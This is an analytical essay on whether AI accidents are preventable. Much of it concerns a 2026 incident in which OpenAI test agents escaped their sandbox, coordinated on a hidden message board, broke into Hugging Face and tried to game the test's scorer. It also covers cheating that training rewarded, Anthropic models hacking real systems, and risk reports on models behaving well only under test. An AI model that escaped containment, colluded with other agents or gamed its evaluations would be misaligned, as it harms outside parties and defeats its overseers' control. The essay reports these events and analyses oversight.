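Missing knowledge can itself be a reason to regulate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a proposal by the researcher Wasil to adopt "affirmative safety", a principle of nuclear regulation. Developers would have to show that certain risks were below a set limit before going ahead. On the eve of *Challenger*'s launch, by contrast, engineers had to prove that the booster would fail. Putting the burden of proof on the developer matters most when nobody yet knows how to make a system safe, because the developer then cannot meet it and so cannot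 go ahead.

Regulators could also order AI companies to stop or slow down. In a sense this is a known precaution against every AI accident, just as grounding the fleet would have prevented every shuttle accident. But it doesn't settle whether accidents happen for lack of will or lack of knowledge, because people would still disagree about whether the risk is high enough to justify stopping or slowing down, and they need technical knowledge to estimate that risk.

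Doubting that past disasters were preventable is no reason to relax about the next one. If the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe were 5 percent, the chance of going five years without one would still be 77 percent, so a few quiet years are weak evidence of safety. People tend to take more comfort from them than they should, as shown in the research on near misses. Precautions that work also produce quiet years, so they can look unnecessary.

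### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to do so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

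OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks. OpenAI's technical report instead blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Roese and Vohs would expect this split between people who had some control over a failure and people who did not, but each side also has a legal interest in its version.

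#### Warnings and precautions on record

OpenAI's technical report gives dates for several signals:

| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board in early July |
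| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that an internal service used by the tests had been taken over with administrator-level access | They took it offline and closed the known holes, and hacking tests resumed on July 7 |

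On July 8, agents got back onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until July 19, and the next day it linked its agents to the break-in.

METR, an outside organization, had also given a warning. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the assessment concluded that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR also mentioned the risk of collusion and warned that the danger could grow significantly within months, though it thought that agents could not yet take over. In Erik Dahl's terms this was a strategic warning,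 because it described the kind of trouble that followed in July but not which test would go wrong or who would be attacked.

Some security companies say they knew about the problem for years. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), Snehal Antani, head of Horizon3.ai, says his team saw similar breakouts in 2019 and dismisses the big laboratories' warnings as "fear-mongering". He said this weeks after the break-in, so a log from 2019 would be better evidence than his recollection. He and an executive at another firm recommend treating agents like employees who might turn against the company, by limiting their permissions and recording everything they do on a network.

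OpenAI already had relevant precautions in its public products, including filters, standing instructions and an automatic reviewer of agents' actions. It had left these off so that the test would measure the models' full capabilities. It later found that the setup used in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. It also ran the automatic reviewer on some of the agents' records from the incident and reported that it would have flagged many dangerous actions. This is evidence that the reviewer could detect such actions, but how useful it would have been in June also depends on how often it would have raised false alarms during harmless tests.

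#### What else people were warning about

People were warning OpenAI about other dangers at the same time. In June 2026 Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state's announcement, accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. If the scandal of July 2026 had involved a child and a chatbot, Florida's complaint would now look prophetic, and few people would be rereading METR's report on rogue agents.

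Inside the company, the relevant comparison is with other alerts about agents. According to California's complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to the complaint. The total makes it harder to call the July break-in a rare accident, but it does not show how many incidents came before July or how many had looked as serious as the alert of June 27. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the May and June signals but not how many similar ones had turned out to be harmless. Yudkowsky's question about what else officials were worrying about applies here too, and answering it would require a full list of comparable alerts.

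#### Which precautions the claim fits

OpenAI could not have patched a flaw that nobody had found, but limiting the harm from unknown flaws is old security practice. OpenAI's report says that isolation and minimal permissions are as vital as ever and that nobody should rely on a single control. OpenAI blocked the test workloads' outbound network access within days of discovering the break-in. Much tighter restrictions were therefore technically possible, though this doesn't show how much useful research they would have prevented in June.

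The agents' willingness to cheat is closer to a real gap. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that cheating had become more common during training that contributed to the model mainly responsible, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. But before this review, the company had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at spotting cheating. The rising trend is therefore good evidence of what happened, but staff may not have been able to see it in June.

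Hindsight also makes some of the test's tasks look suspicious. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The record of failures existed before July, but OpenAI connected it to the discussions afterward. Until then, the unsolved tasks just seemed hard, and a test of new abilities needs hard tasks.

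The claim against OpenAI is strongest for its decision to resume testing on July 7. By then responders knew that the tests had led to an administrator-level compromise of a service inside the company, which is much more alarming than one odd network alert. Others at the company had seen agents reach the internet and use a shared message board, but those in charge did not know what this meant. Keeping the tests paused until someone had put these observations together would have required no new science, though it would have delayed the testing, perhaps by weeks.

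A pause alone might only have postponed the break-in, since agents found a new way out one day after the tests resumed. A pause would have prevented it if OpenAI had used the time to isolate the tests properly, as it did later in July. OpenAI would probably have done this if people had understood what they were dealing with. It concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some signals could have led to an earlier response. That concession does not settle what a careful manager should have done on July 7, but the signals look serious enough without hindsight.

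There is little outside evidence on this point. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on July 7 to 13, so they did not investigate the earlier incidents. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary that they also did not assess how effective the safeguards were. The table of early signals therefore relies on OpenAI's own account, and the company chose what to include. A court could obtain the underlying alerts and messages. But California is suing under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, so the case may not depend on whether a careful laboratory would have kept the tests off.

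OpenAI told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the laboratories have all identified it, the hazard was widely known, which supports the first part of a claim that the hack was preventable. It does not show whether the laboratories had no remedy or had one that none of them used.

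One of Anthropic's incidents is easier to classify. Three of its models hacked real systems during security testing after a "misunderstanding" with an outside evaluator left them with internet access. Checking the connection before the test would probably have caught this. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, attributes the incidents at both Anthropic and OpenAI to "preventable security mistakes". That description fits Anthropic's incident well but only part of OpenAI's, which also involved unknown flaws and behavior that developers do not know how to train away reliably.

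### Risk reports as prior records

If an AI system causes a disaster in 2029, investigators will want to know what its developer believed beforehand. They may have better records than the NTSB had for the Key Bridge collapse, because some developers now publish risk assessments before anything has gone wrong. In October 2025, Anthropic released a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, with one internal and one outside review. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible".

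Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. Suppose a model later caused harm after behaving well only when it recognized a test. Investigators could use the report to show that the company knew of this hazard beforehand, but they would need other evidence to show that it had a remedy.

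Outside reviews record disagreement before a disaster happens, so a board investigating one in 2029 could not dismiss that disagreement as hindsight. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion".

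In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's October 2026 review of the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. This reasoning is especially useful to have on record because it would stop applying once the models became far more capable. A developer that still relied on the 2026 rating after that would have had warning that the main reason for the rating no longer held.

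Investigators would have to allow for the vagueness of ratings such as "low" in these records. If one reader takes "low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another takes it to mean 1 in 20, the second could use the Hand formula to justify spending 50 times as much as the first on the same precaution. Nobody can check whether the risks a company rates "low" happen too often either, as they could if the company had recorded dated percentages.

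The companies also control much of what becomes public. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted parts of it, though it did neither. If companies use their vetoes, the published reviews will look more favorable than the full set that reviewers wrote. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so later investigators will know what to ask for, provided that Anthropic keeps the evidence.

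A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. People would quote the finding about the threshold after a disaster, but the finding of low risk after several safe years.

Long reports make such selective quotation easy. The August report has 186 pages and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. Whatever goes wrong, someone will probably find a passage that seems to predict it. Before deciding that the company had singled out the danger that occurred, investigators should count all the dangers in the report and note the stated likelihood of each.

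After the Hugging Face break-in, METR urged AI companies to log agents' misbehavior systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If the logs also include incidents that ended harmlessly and hazards that staff fixed in time, a future board could see how often an alert like the one of June 27 was followed by no harm.
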